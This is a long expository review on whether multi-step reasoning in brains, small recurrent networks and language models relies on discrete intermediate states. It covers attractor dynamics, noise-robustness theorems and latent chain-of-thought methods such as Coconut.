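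According to global workspace theory, specialised parts of the brain compete for access to a shared workspace, which makes the winning information available to all of them. *Learning to Chain Operations by Routing Information* (2025) applies this idea to artificial neural networks and cites Sackur and Dehaene's result as a reason to do so. In *A spiking neural architecture for conscious chaining of mental operations*, Chateau-Laurent, Eliasmith and Thill built a workspace from simulated spiking neurons to model the same task of adding two to a number and comparing the result with five.

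In *The human Turing machine* (2011), Zylberberg, Dehaene and colleagues proposed a more detailed mechanism. At each step, many processes work in parallel on what the person sees and remembers. Their results feed a slow system that selects one "production", a rule such as "if the digit is 4 and the task is to add two, store 6". Groups of neurons accumulate evidence for competing productions, much as neurons in the parietal cortex accumulate evidence while a monkey decides where to look. The chosen production changes what the sensory and memory neurons represent, and the next step begins.

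This resembles a transformer that writes a chain of thought. If the proposal is right, human reasoning has a discrete event at every step. But that event is only the choice of which production to run next, and the production could still store a graded value, such as an estimated distance.

### What response times can show

The main evidence for a slow serial stage comes from response times. Sigman and Dehaene (2005), in *Parsing a Cognitive Task*, had people compare numbers while also identifying tones. They explained the response times with a three-stage model: perception, a decision based on noisy evidence, and a response. Perception and response can overlap with another task, but the brain makes only one central decision at a time.

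Chaining takes time on top of this. *The cost of serially chaining two cognitive operations* (Fan, Singh and colleagues, 2011) compared pairs of tasks in which the second task needed the first one's result with pairs in which it did not. People were slower and their response times varied more when the tasks formed a chain.

Response times can therefore show the order of operations, how far they overlap and whether one has to wait for another, but not whether the brain stores the intermediate result in an attractor. Suppose one brain waits until its activity has settled into a discrete state for 6, and another passes on a graded value near 6 but needs the same time to send it to the right place. Both would take equally long to answer "larger than five".

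Lecture slides from the Collège de France (2006) compare human arithmetic with a computer's. The time people take for a complex calculation is roughly the sum of the times for its elementary operations, as in a serial machine. But unlike a classical computer program, people take longer to compare two numbers that are close together, as if they were comparing graded quantities. The same person may thus handle a digit as an exact symbol in one operation and as an approximate amount in the next.

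Timing helps to estimate how much protection an intermediate result needs. Zylberberg, Fernández Slezak and colleagues, in *The Brain's Router*, put the duration of a serial step at 100 to 500 milliseconds. A result needed only for the next step therefore has to last half a second at most, far less than the 17 seconds after which attractors began to help in the colour simulations. If a person sets a result aside during a long calculation, it might have to last through 34 to 170 steps before attractors helped. These figures cover only diffusion while the result is held in memory, not errors in calculating it.

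Errors would be more informative than response times. Suppose people imagine an arrow and turn it nine times by multiples of 30°, and each turn adds a random error of about 3°. If the brain stores the direction as a continuous value, the typical error after nine turns is 9°. If it rounds to the nearest of the twelve possible directions after every turn, almost all the answers are exactly right, and the rare mistakes are off by 30° or more. Sackur and Dehaene's participants could only answer "larger" or "smaller", so their answers cannot show whether the brain rounds between steps.

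### Reasoning without language

Even if people reason in discrete steps, the steps need not be words. Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, tested two men with severe aphasia (loss of language) from extensive damage to the language areas in the left half of the brain. Both men scored at or near chance on several grammar tests and had great difficulty working out who did what to whom in sentences such as "The diver splashed the dolphin".

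The men then had to work out the rule that turned one list of numbers into another and apply it to a new list. For instance, they saw 5, 7 become 7, 5, 7 and had to work out what 8, 6, 3 would become. One man solved 19 of 25 rules and the other 39 of 40, and neither differed significantly from a group of 40 people without brain damage. On a test of completing patterns of shapes, they scored 2.3 and 1.8 standard deviations above the average for their age. MIT's *Separating logic and language* adds that patients could use gestures or sketches to communicate the rules they had found.

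Kean and colleagues also scanned the brains of 29 healthy adults. They first located each person's language network by comparing brain activity while the person read sentences and lists of made-up words. This network responded slightly more when people had to find a number rule than when they only applied one, but the difference in its response to sentences and made-up words was more than four times as large. People also had to read logical arguments, and the harder ones activated the language network no more than the easier ones. Finding rules engaged a network that is active in many kinds of demanding tasks, and the harder arguments engaged still other areas.

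The evidence from other brain scans is less clear. *Neural basis of linguistic factors involved in thought*, a study of native signers, found activity in language areas during a reasoning task. But an area can be active without being necessary, and the two men with aphasia reasoned without most of their language areas.

Two patients are a small sample, though few people have lost so much language. Both men had learned to reason before their injuries, so the study does not show whether children need language to learn logic. The men also did not take the test that isolates deduction, because it uses sentences.

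Still, the results count against the idea that adults must put each reasoning step into words. They do not show that people can reason reliably over many steps without external symbols, because the men worked on paper, where the digits stayed in view and could not drift. Kean and colleagues suggest that words, digits and diagrams can help thinking by storing partial results outside the mind. A language model gains something similar from writing tokens, although the symbols people use need not be verbal.

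The study also doesn't show that the steps are discrete. The formats that Kean and colleagues consider for logical thought include abstract symbols, which people combine according to rules, and analogue simulations, in which people picture a situation and see what follows. Abstract symbols would be discrete, but a simulation could use graded positions and sizes throughout.

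## Small recurrent networks trained on multi-step tasks

Artificial networks are easier to study than animals and people because researchers can read every number in the network at every step and can choose a task for which they know each correct intermediate result. Most of these studies use recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and compute each new state from the previous state and the next symbol.

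The simplest tasks for this purpose come from finite automata. A finite automaton is an idealised machine with a fixed number of states. It reads a string one symbol at a time, and a table gives its next state based on its current state and the symbol. The automaton below computes parity, which is whether a string contains an even or odd number of 1s.

| Current condition | Next condition after a 0 | Next condition after a 1 |
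|---|---|---|
| Even | Even | Odd |
| Odd | Odd | Even |

It starts at "even", so the string 1101 takes it to odd, even, even and finally odd.

Parity is a strict test of whether a network can carry out a long calculation. Each step needs the result of the previous one, which the network has to remember because it doesn't appear in the string. A single mistake reverses the answer unless a later mistake cancels it. The rule is the same for strings of any length, so researchers can train a network on short strings and test it on long ones.

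A single artificial neuron can do the task. Its activity s starts at 1 and is positive when the number of 1s so far is even and negative when it is odd. After a 0 the new activity is tanh(gs), and after a 1 it is −tanh(gs). Tanh is an S-shaped curve that keeps the activity between −1 and 1, and g is the strength of the neuron's feedback to itself. If g is 0.9, the size of the activity falls to 0.11 after 15 symbols and to 0.003 after 50. If g is 2, it settles at 0.96.

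Without noise, both versions are always right, because the sign is always right. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.01 added after every symbol, the version with g = 0.9 almost never makes a mistake on 15 symbols, but it is right only about 55 per cent of the time on 50 symbols. The version with g = 2 has discrete attractors. Each step removes about five sixths of a small error, so it keeps working on far longer strings, a difference that a test on short strings would not reveal.

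### What noise forces on a network

Casey (1996), in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation, with Application to Recurrent Neural Networks*, proved that any recurrent network that does the work of a finite automaton must organise its states to match the conditions of the smallest automaton for the task. The textbook section *DTRNN based on sigmoid units* spells out what this means for a network that has to tolerate errors. Each condition q has its own region X_q of network states. The regions do not overlap, and each has some volume. For every symbol k,

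f_k(X_q) ⊆ X_r,

where f_k is the change that the network makes when it reads k, and r is the condition that should follow q. Every point in a region, not just its centre, must therefore land in the correct next region.

In the parity neuron with g = 2, the region for "even" could run from 0.5 to 1.2, since noise can push the activity slightly past 1. Reading a 0 moves activity anywhere in this region to between 0.76 and 0.98. Noise of up to 0.2 in either direction then leaves it between 0.56 and 1.18, still inside the region. The regions for "even" and "odd" cannot overlap, because a state in both would lead to the same later answers whether the parity so far was even or odd, and those answers would be wrong in one of the two cases.

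Reading a 0 does not change the parity, so each region maps into itself and must contain an attractor, though not necessarily a single point. Separate attractors are mathematically necessary for an exact task with strings of unlimited length and noise at every step.

Casey also concluded that a noisy recurrent network of finite size can do only what some finite automaton can do. *Correction to Proof That Recurrent Neural Networks Can Robustly Recognize Only Regular Languages* (Casey, 1998) fixed a technical error in the original proof. Geometry gives an intuition for the result. Suppose noise can shift a neuron's activity by up to 0.1 either way. Each region must then be at least 0.2 wide, so at most nine regions fit between −1 and 1 without touching. With ten such neurons the limit is 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion regions, so the number of distinguishable states is finite but can be large.

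This proof assumes that the noise never exceeds a fixed size and that the network never makes a mistake. In *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, Maass and Orponen allowed almost any distribution of noise and required only that the probability of a correct answer exceed one half by a fixed margin. Such networks can still recognise only regular languages, the sets of strings that a finite automaton can recognise. If the maximum noise is small enough, they can recognise every regular language. Ben-Hur and Roitershtein note in *On Probabilistic Analog Automata* that continuous systems without noise can in principle simulate a Turing machine, the standard idealisation of a general-purpose computer.

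The result is very different for Gaussian noise because it has no maximum. In *A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets*, Maass and Sontag proved that a recurrent network with Gaussian noise cannot even determine, for strings of every length, whether the string began with a 0. Beyond some length, its answer can depend only on the last few symbols. The network cannot compute parity either, because parity depends on every symbol.

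In the proof, noise gives the network at least some small chance c, at every step, of jumping to a state that has nothing to do with its previous one. Two runs that started differently gradually become indistinguishable, and after n steps the probability of any given answer differs between them by at most

(1 − c)ⁿ.

For the network to be right 95 per cent of the time, this difference must be at least 0.9. The bound rules out that accuracy after about 105,000 steps if c is one in a million, and after about 105 billion steps if c is one in a trillion.

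The theorem is therefore much less of an obstacle for calculations of limited length. Maass and Sontag also show that a noisy network can carry out any fixed number of logical steps as reliably as its designer likes, without extra neurons. The designer does this by multiplying all the connection strengths by a large factor, which pushes each neuron towards one of the flat ends of its S-shaped curve.

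These results strongly support the claim that exact calculations of unlimited length need discrete states. They do not apply to calculations whose answers are graded and only have to be approximately right. They concern the network's internal state, so they are not evidence that reasoning in words is better than latent reasoning.

### States that merge on longer strings

A theorem about what a reliable network must look like does not guarantee that training will produce one, and in *Learning finite state machines with self-clustering recurrent networks* (Zeng, Goodman and Smyth, 1993), training rarely did. The same researchers describe the experiments in a conference paper, *Self-Clustering Recurrent Networks*. They trained networks with four or five neurons to imitate automata with two to seven states. One network had to accept strings of 0s and 1s that never contain three 0s in a row. Another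 had to act as a vending machine, adding up nickels, dimes and quarters until the total exceeded 30 cents.

Zeng and colleagues trained the network on the rule about three 0s using 100 random strings of up to 15 symbols. During training, the network's states gathered into separate clusters, and the network jumped between them as it read a string, just as an automaton moves between states. It learned to classify every training string correctly. But when they tested it on strings of up to 50 symbols, the clusters spread towards each other and merged.

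The same thing happened in 14 of the 15 networks that had learned their tasks. This count excludes the vending machine task, where a network can classify long strings of coins without remembering much, because any long string is worth more than 30 cents.

The researchers could nevertheless extract a correct automaton from the trained networks. They divided the recorded states into about 20 clusters, started the network at the centre of each one, let it read a single symbol, and noted which centre was nearest to the new state. Merging redundant clusters then gave the smallest automaton for the task. But restarting from a centre at every step rounds the network's state, and the network did no such rounding when it ran by itself.

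*Fool's Gold* warns more generally that an automaton extracted from a network may be an illusion, either because the network is sensitive to tiny differences in its starting state or because the observer's measurements are discrete. Inferring discrete states in the brain from the limited precision of its neurons is the same mistake.

Zeng and colleagues then rounded the activity of a network they had already trained. Its accuracy on the training strings fell from 100 to 85 per cent, and it did even worse on longer strings. The rounded values did not match the clusters that the network had learned to use.

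Rounding during training worked much better. Before feeding a neuron's activity back into the network, Zeng and colleagues replaced it with 0.8 if it was at least 0.5, and with 0.2 otherwise. Training normally adjusts each connection according to how a small change to it would affect the error, but a small change usually has no effect on a rounded value. They therefore used the slope of the smooth curve that gives the activity before rounding. Training took about 30 per cent more passes through the data. For the rule about three 0s, the network used six states, equivalent to the four states of the smallest automaton. Because the network receives only 0.2s and 0.8s back, it classifies strings of any length correctly.

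This agrees with the telephone essay's reply about quantisation, that a model has to learn to use the permitted values. It does not show that networks need explicit rounding, because one of the 15 ordinary networks kept its clusters. *Constructing Deterministic Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Omlin and Giles, 1996) also shows how to choose the connections so that a network of smooth neurons stays stable. Like the parity neuron with g = 2, such a network has continuous activity but restores it at every step. Ordinary training on short strings does little to favour this solution.

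A newer method, *DeepDFA*, starts with smooth activity and gradually pushes it towards 0 or 1 during training. Once the activity is close enough to those values, the network behaves exactly like an automaton.

### Cleaning up a result before the next step

Zeng and colleagues fixed the permitted values in advance. Das and Mozer instead let a network learn where its discrete states should be. Their method assumes that the correct state belongs to a finite set and that inaccurate connections have added noise to it. This noise is systematic rather than random, like most of a language model's errors.

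In *On the Computational Utility of Consciousness*, Mathis and Mozer applied the idea to adding two-digit numbers. Their network computed a sum such as 48 + 62 in three steps. It first added 8 + 2, giving a 0 and a carried 1, then added the tens, and finally wrote the leading digit. Each partial result went back into the network as input for the next step.

In each step, a fast stage computed an approximate answer, and a slower attractor network then cleaned it up. A separate group of neurons represented each digit, with one neuron for each possible value. The attractors were the states in which each group had either one active neuron or, if the digit was still unknown, none. For example, if the fast stage left the neuron for 0 at an activity of 0.7 and the neuron for 1 at 0.3, the clean-up stage would raise the first to full activity and silence the second.

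The clean-up stage encoded nothing about addition. It could only turn an unclear answer into a valid one, which might be the wrong digit. Even so, networks with this stage solved more new problems than networks without it, whatever the size of the training set. The fast stage's answers were often inaccurate but still within the correct digit's basin of attraction.

Mathis and Mozer also trained a network on two sequences, ABCD and AEFG. After A, the states for B and E both became partly active. With clean-up, the network settled on B and finished the sequence, but without it the two sequences blended and the network completed neither. Settling on B early was harmless here because both continuations were correct, but it would have been a mistake in a problem where later evidence showed that E was right.

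In a last simulation, one module passed its result to another. The second module changed its state when the first held a valid state for 50 time steps, but not when the first held that state for only 30 or held a mixture of two states. Mathis and Mozer proposed that people are conscious of valid states that last long enough to affect other modules. This proposal would fit the later finding that people could not chain two operations on a digit they had not consciously seen, although the simulation does not test the theory in people.

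The addition took only three steps, and Mathis and Mozer wired the attractors by hand. Mozer, Kazakov and Lindsey (2018), in *State-Denoised Recurrent Neural Networks*, instead trained the attractors and used them to clean up the network's whole state after every symbol. During training, they added Gaussian noise to the states the network visited and taught a separate attractor network to recover the originals. The attractor network ran for 5 to 15 iterations between symbols.

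| Task | Length | Training examples | Effect of cleaning, compared with an ordinary recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the number of 1s odd? | 10 symbols | 256 | Better on new strings and on noisy ones |
| Are most of the symbols 1s? | 11 to 35 symbols | 100 for each length | Better on short new strings and long noisy ones; no difference on long new ones |
| Does the string obey the rules of a small automaton? | Up to 20 symbols | 50 to 800 | Better |
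| Is the second half a mirror image of the first? | 11 or 20 symbols | 5,000 | Up to 70 per cent fewer errors |
| Which part of speech is each word? | Sentences | Varied | Clearly better when examples were few |

On the four artificial tasks, Mozer and colleagues also tested a network with the same extra neurons and iterations but without the training to remove noise. It generally did worse than the network with that training, so the extra computation does not explain the gain. On parity, training to remove noise helped much more than switching to gated recurrent units, a more elaborate type of neuron that engineers consider an important advance.

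The researchers expected cleaning to reduce the number of states that the network used for parity. They divided the possible states into small boxes and calculated the entropy, which measures how widely the states were spread among the boxes. The entropy fell from 4.03 to 3.70. A network that used only two boxes would have an entropy of at most 1, so the trained network was still far from the two-state ideal. This is consistent with Casey's theorem, because each of the two regions can contain many states.

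How much noise the attractor network should remove from the state depends on the task. It hardly changed the state when trained with too little noise, and it merged states that the task needed to keep apart when trained with too much. Its capacity is also limited. In a separate test with vectors of 50 numbers, an attractor network of 100 neurons removed noise well until it had to store about 100 patterns, after which its performance fell more steeply.

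Mozer and colleagues tested each network on strings about as long as those in its training set, which is the main limitation for the argument about long reasoning. Better accuracy on new strings of ten symbols shows that cleaning helps a network learn the rule from few examples, but not that the network would still be right after 100 symbols, where Zeng's networks would have had trouble.

In *State-Reification Networks*, Lamb, Binas and colleagues (2019) looked at longer sequences, but used the cleaning network to detect drift rather than correct it. They trained a recurrent language model on Wikipedia text, one character at a time, then had it generate text by feeding each character it chose back in as the next input. To see whether its internal states still resembled those from training, they measured how much the cleaning network changed them. This change was 103 per cent of its value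 on real text after 50 characters, 112 per cent after 180 and 134 per cent after 300.

Choosing a discrete symbol at every step did not stop the model's states from drifting away from those it had reached in training. This may be partly because the model also passed a continuous state from step to step, and partly because the text it generated became less like Wikipedia.

### What networks learn on their own

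Ordinary training can produce a continuous attractor when a task involves a graded quantity. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019) examined networks that had learned to judge whether a text was positive or negative. The researchers found fixed points that lay approximately on a line, and calculated how small changes around each one would grow or shrink. As a network read a text, its state moved along the line, and its position recorded the balance of positive and negative evidence so far.

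Such a network would forget early words if it leaked along the line, as the earlier pair of neurons did when their feedback was 1 per cent too weak. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) checked for such a leak in a network trained on a simplified task, and found that at each point on the line, a change in one direction kept almost exactly its full size.

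The simplified task also included words that change the effect of the words after them. "Not" reversed the meaning of the next four words, and "extremely" strengthened only the next one. The network handled these with changes that faded over the right number of steps, while the overall judgement stayed on the line.

When a network sorts texts into more than two categories, its attractors typically form a simplex instead of a line, according to *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026). The simplex has N − 1 dimensions for N categories, so it is a triangle for three categories and a tetrahedron for four. The network's state stays continuous until the end, when it is converted into a discrete answer.

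Rounding earlier would erase weak evidence, just as a chain of small wells erases small inputs. If a review contained ten mildly positive words worth 0.3 each, rounding the total to the nearest whole number after every word would give 0 instead of 3.

A single network can also combine several kinds of dynamics. In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) trained networks on 15 tasks modelled on animal experiments. In one task, the network had to remember a direction through a delay and then respond in that direction, while in another it had to respond in the opposite direction.

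During the delay, the network held the direction on an approximate ring attractor, oriented so that the stored value had no effect on the output. When the signal to respond arrived, the ring rotated in the space of possible states, and the value began to drive the output. The network could therefore keep a graded value stable and use it later without first making it discrete.

In a network trained on only these two tasks, both used the same ring. Before the delay, an unstable fixed point separated two stable ones. Its position differed slightly between the tasks, which sent the state towards a different stable point in each. Each trial so combined a discrete branch with a graded memory. But the signal that identified the task stayed on throughout, so the network did not have to store which branch it had taken.

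Driscoll and colleagues call these reusable patterns of activity dynamical motifs. They found attractors, decision boundaries and rotations that networks used for several tasks and could recombine to learn a new task quickly. Networks almost ten times larger, trained without noise, still shared motifs between tasks, so neither noise nor a shortage of neurons can fully explain why networks settle on the same few structures.

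Discrete attractors can also emerge when a network has to produce symbols. In *Discrete, compositional, and symbolic representations through attractor dynamics*, Nam, Elmoznino and colleagues (2023) trained a model to describe images in a private code. The model turns an image into a vector, which its partly random dynamics move step by step towards an attractor. A decoder then converts the result into a sequence of symbols.

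Each basin stands for a whole sequence of symbols. In the researchers' illustration, an image of a red square could lead to a basin whose symbols together mean "top right large red square". The basins and the meanings of the symbols developed during training, without being specified in advance. The model performed about as well as models whose codes come from a built-in list of discrete vectors.

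The attractors serve the same function as choosing from a list does in those models, so discretisation can take place inside a network's continuous dynamics. However, training rewarded the model for producing discrete symbols, which may be why the basins formed. The model also settles only once for each image, whereas a chain of reasoning would use one settled result to compute another.

### Exact results and graded ones

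Discrete states help most when later steps turn a small error into a wrong answer. In parity, an error that crosses the boundary between even and odd flips the running result at every later step. Carrying a digit in addition is similar. Small errors matter less when a network judges sentiment from a running total or remembers a direction, since a direction that drifts by 2° is still useful.

Deciding whether most symbols in a string are 1s falls in between. The correct running total, the number of 1s minus the number of 0s, is always a whole number, so rounding could in principle keep it exact. But in about three quarters of random 35-symbol strings, the final total is at least 3 away from zero, and an error of less than 3 cannot change the answer. So a good approximation often suffices, and a clean-up stage that merges neighbouring totals could do harm. This may be why cleaning made no difference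 on the longest new strings in Mozer and colleagues' experiment.

The number of valid states is harder to extrapolate from these experiments. An automaton with seven conditions needs only seven regions, but the partial results in a mathematical proof or a computer program can take far too many values for each to have its own attractor. Mathis and Mozer's design suggests that separate groups of neurons could instead clean up separate parts of a result. Three groups of ten neurons, with each group holding one digit or none, allow 11³ = 1,331 valid combinations with 30 neurons. In their network, though, people decided how to divide the result into parts.

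An automaton also receives a new symbol at every step, whereas someone working through a proof has to choose each next step. The three-step addition task comes closest to that among these experiments, but the order of its steps was fixed. Experiments on small networks can show that internal clean-up works and that ordinary training on short problems often fails to produce it. They cannot establish whether a much larger network, such as a transformer that reuses its layers, would learn to divide its partial results into parts and restore each one as it reasons.

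## Language models that feed back vectors instead of words

Small recurrent networks trained on short problems rarely learned to restore their own states. Researchers can look for the same weakness in language models by taking a model that reasons in tokens, replacing its tokens with vectors, and measuring the change in accuracy. If small errors are the main problem, accuracy should drop more as the number of steps between tokens grows.

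### Coconut

*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced Coconut ("chain of continuous thought"). After reading a question, the paper's version of GPT-2 feeds its last internal vector back as the next input a fixed number of times, then writes the answer in tokens.

An ordinary model has not been trained to take such vectors as input, so Hao and colleagues removed the written steps gradually. One of their problems has four steps: 4 − 2 = 2, 2 ÷ 0.5 = 4, 12 ÷ 4 = 3 and 100 × 3 = 300. The model first learns to write all four. Over the next three stages, two vectors replace the first step, four replace the first two, and six replace the first three. A last stage removes any remaining steps without adding vectors. Training scores only the remaining text, so the vectors have to help the model predict that text but don't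 have to represent the steps they replaced.

The researchers tested Coconut on school math problems from GSM8K and on two sets of logic problems about invented categories, ProntoQA and ProsQA. In ProntoQA, the model must decide whether a statement follows from a list of facts. ProsQA requires more searching because many of its facts lead to dead ends. Coconut took six latent steps on all three.

| Version of GPT-2 | GSM8K | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
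|---|---|---|---|
| Written chain of thought | 42.9% | 98.8% | 77.5% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 99.8% | 97.0% |
| Same stages, with a fixed "pause" token in place of each vector | 24.1% | 100.0% | 96.6% |
| Same stages, with nothing in place of the text | 21.6% | 99.9% | 95.5% |
| Answer only | 16.5% | 93.8% | 76.7% |

On ProsQA, Coconut beat the written chain by almost 20 percentage points, but so did the versions that fed back no vectors. The gradual training therefore explains nearly all of the gain. On GSM8K, feeding back vectors helped, since Coconut scored 10 points more than the version with pause tokens. Coconut still scored about 9 points less than the written chain.

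*Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* attributes the loss on GSM8K to accumulated error, but errors have little time to accumulate in six steps. By the earlier formula, if the steps leave existing errors unchanged, the typical error after six steps is 2.4 times that of a single step. If each step enlarges existing errors by 5 per cent, it is 2.8 times. Each step would have to double existing errors for it to reach 37 times. The paper's guarantee for written chains also covers only errors too small to change the chosen token, so it does not show how often a written chain goes wrong.

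Hao and colleagues' other results don't look like accumulation either. Accuracy on GSM8K rose steadily as they increased the number of vectors per written step from zero to two. With three, it fell slightly and varied more, but the training error had jumped at the start of the last training stage, so the model may not have learned to use three vectors properly. The written chain also allowed more computation, averaging 25 tokens compared with Coconut's six vectors and about two tokens.

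On ProsQA, the researchers also ran one trained model with zero to six vectors and let it write the rest of the chain. Accuracy rose with the number of vectors. This test compares the same model with and without discretisation, but the chains had at most six steps, and the main risk in this task is choosing a wrong path too early.

Larger models gained less from Coconut. With one vector per written step, Llama 3.2-3B scored 31.7 per cent on GSM8K, up from 26.0 when answering directly, and Llama 3-8B scored 43.6, up from 42.2. Hao and colleagues suggest that these models' extensive training on language makes it harder for them to switch to vectors.

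### Several branches in one vector

Hao and colleagues instead suggest that Coconut succeeds on ProsQA because one vector can hold several branches of a search. In one of their problems, Tom is a terpus and a dumpus, and the model must decide whether he is a lempus or a scrompus. Every terpus is a fompus, gerpus, brimpus and lorpus, and every brimpus is a lempus, so Tom is a lempus. A written chain has to pick one category at a time, and it can get stuck if it picks "dumpus" because nothing follows from being a dumpus.

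A vector could instead represent a set of categories as the sum of their individual vectors, which researchers call a superposition. After one step the sum would include terpus and dumpus, and after two steps it would include all four categories that a terpus belongs to. One more step would reach lempus without the model choosing between the branches.

*Reasoning by Superposition* (2025) proves that a two-layer transformer can search this way. The transformer needs D latent steps to decide whether one point in a network of n points can be reached from another. D is the network's diameter, the greatest number of links that separate any two connected points. The best known method for written chains takes a number of steps proportional to n², though nobody has proved that a faster one is impossible. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025) examines how training could produce such vectors.

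Superposition also makes noise a bigger problem. If a vector of length 1 combines four branches equally, each in its own perpendicular direction, each branch contributes a length of 0.5. With 100 branches, each contributes 0.1, so the same amount of noise is larger relative to each branch. Rounding the vector to a single token would remove the noise but also delete every branch except one.

Hao and colleagues tested whether Coconut's vectors held several branches by making the model resume writing after one or two latent steps and recording the probabilities it gave to different categories. In one problem, the most likely category after the first step had a probability of 0.33. After the second, the model gave 0.87 to a category on another branch. Across the test set, the probabilities were also more concentrated after the second step. This looks like a search that narrows down, but a model's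 probabilities are also spread out when it is merely uncertain what to write.

*The Illusion of Superposition?* (2026) compared models trained from scratch to reason in vectors, existing models adapted to do so, and models given mixtures of word vectors without further training. Only the models trained from scratch showed signs of superposition. The others either collapsed the branches into one or did not use them, and found shortcuts to the answer. Coconut is an adapted model, so this result fits the strong ProsQA scores of its versions without vectors. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) makes the related argument that a model's chess performance comes from its trained weights rather than its latent vectors.

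*LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion. It tested mathematics problems with several possible solutions and found that latent steps supported three or four of them on average. This does not necessarily mean that the model pursues several solutions at once, because different solutions may share intermediate results and a vector can contain information that the model never uses. Superposition therefore has strong theoretical support, but there is only weak evidence for it in the adapted language models that most studies use.

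### Parallel steps and random samples

Following several branches at once is a kind of parallel computation, and Xu and Sato compare how well latent reasoning and written chains handle parallel computation in general. Their result about adding numbers in pairs shows that latent reasoning can be faster, but it doesn't rule out that a written chain could match it. So they also prove that, for some number of steps that grows slowly with the size of the problem, latent reasoning can solve problems that a written chain cannot. The proof assumes that deeper circuits of logic gates can do more than shallower ones of similar size, which nobody has proved.

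The circuits in this construction work with values of 0 and 1, and the latent reasoner's vectors hold many of these values at once. The reasoner's arithmetic has limited precision and no random noise. The proof therefore shows the benefit of handling many discrete values in parallel, but it does not show that a graded state can survive a long calculation.

Xu and Sato used looped models, which have recurrent depth, in their experiments because these were easier to train than Coconut. One task was to combine 64 operations, much like the earlier task of combining reorderings of five objects. The looped model got 0.8 per cent of the answers right with four passes and 100 per cent with six. Combining 64 items in pairs also takes six rounds. A written chain got 0.8 per cent right with 16 steps and 100 per cent with 32. Another task was to determine whether two points in a 32-point network were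 connected. The looped model was 99 per cent accurate with six passes, while the written chain was 88 per cent accurate with 32 steps and 100 per cent with 64.

Written chains of thought have the advantage when random sampling helps. Suppose you want to estimate how many settings of 30 on-off switches satisfy a complicated rule. There are about a billion settings, but if you try 1,000 at random and 300 satisfy the rule, the total is probably near 300 million. A model that picks its tokens at random can produce such samples as it writes, while a latent reasoner that makes no random choices follows the same path every time.

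This is why a written chain can efficiently estimate certain counts that such a latent reasoner cannot. Xu and Sato's proof assumes that random methods are more powerful than deterministic ones for these problems. In another experiment, both kinds of model had to colour a network at random so that connected points had different colours. The written chain covered the valid colourings fairly evenly, while the looped model kept returning to a small subset.

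This advantage comes from randomness rather than from words. Adding suitable noise to a latent reasoner's vectors could also produce random samples, but the noise would damage any exact value stored in the vectors.

### Between vectors and words

Soft tokens, the weighted mixtures of word vectors mentioned earlier, are a compromise between feeding back vectors and feeding back words. If the model gives "6" a probability of 0.7 and "8" a probability of 0.3, its next input is 0.7 times the vector for "6" plus 0.3 times the vector for "8". The model then processes this mixture in one pass instead of working out each continuation separately. This only approximates working them out separately, because the model's output for the mixture generally differs from the weighted average of its outputs for "6" and "8".

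*SofT-GRPO* (2025) explains that existing models can process soft tokens without extra training because these tokens stay within the region spanned by ordinary token vectors. This also limits errors in a way somewhat like a continuous attractor. The averaging removes any error that would take the input outside the region, but a small error can still change the weights, for example from 0.70 and 0.30 to 0.68 and 0.32.

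*Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* trained models on chains of hundreds of soft tokens, compared with Coconut's six steps. The models did best when they were trained with soft tokens and then run with ordinary ones. This is some of the better evidence that discretisation helps, since the same trained model did better with it. But an overall advantage doesn't show that errors had accumulated along the chain. The noise added during training may have helped the model discover good solutions that it could then carry out more easily with ordinary tokens.

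Another model can use continuous steps for just the start of its reasoning. *Geometric Latent Reasoning Induces Shorter Generations in LLMs* (2026) tested a version of Qwen3-1.7B on GSM8K with and without these steps. The median length of the model's successful solutions was about 1,000 tokens when it used exact token vectors throughout, and below 200 when it started with five or ten continuous steps. A shorter solution leaves fewer chances for a mistake, but these lengths do not show which version was more accurate.

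A model can also reason in discrete symbols that aren't words. In the 2025 paper *Token Assorted*, DiJia Su and colleagues compressed the early part of written solutions into symbols from a learned codebook. One network turns a stretch of text into vectors and replaces each vector with the nearest entry in the codebook. The language model then learns to produce these symbols, followed by ordinary text. Like the private code proposed in the telephone essay, these symbols are discrete but not directly readable.

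*SCOPE* (Zhou and Li, 2026) instead uses a code designed by people. Its small model, with 135 million parameters, proves mathematical statements by choosing from 194 operations, and a separate program carries out each operation exactly and returns the result. The model solved 191 of 218 problems, making about six decisions on each. When Zhou and Li trained a model to write the complete proofs as text, it got 96 per cent of the tokens right on proofs similar to its training data but solved none of the 218 problems.

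One wrong number usually ruins a proof, so the risk of failure grows with each number, as it does with each token in a sampled chain. If a model gets each number right 95 per cent of the time and a proof depends on 15 numbers, the chance of a correct proof is at most about 46 per cent. Exact calculation outside the model prevented these mistakes, but writing tokens did not.

*State Stream Transformer (SST) V2* (Aviss, 2026) keeps the tokens and adds a continuous state alongside them. Each layer stores its output at one position and mixes it into its own calculation at the next. The trained model gives this stored state a weight of 2.4 to 3.5 per cent. If the layers did not amplify it, about 3 per cent of a stored value would reach the next position and only 0.09 per cent the one after. Small errors would therefore fade quickly, along with any result the model had not stored elsewhere.

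The model can also make up to four passes before choosing each token. Aviss added the mechanism to an existing model with 27 billion parameters and trained it on 6,579 school mathematics examples. The resulting model correctly answered 61.1 per cent of GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, compared with 46.0 per cent for a model with matching training but no continuous state.

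However, the higher figure relied on an oracle that chose the best number of passes for each question. This in effect gave the model up to four attempts, so the figure is an upper limit on what it could achieve by choosing the number itself. More passes did not always help, and Aviss could predict from the state at the first written token whether they would preserve the eventual answer or spoil it.

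### Agents that switch between vectors and text

The systems so far either took few latent steps or stayed close to ordinary tokens. In *Hybrid Reasoning Agents*, Zou, Qi and colleagues (2026) let a model take many latent steps but return to text whenever it uses a tool or states an important conclusion. They built versions of Qwen3 with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. *HybridCoT* similarly keeps mathematical operations as text and compresses much of the rest into vectors.

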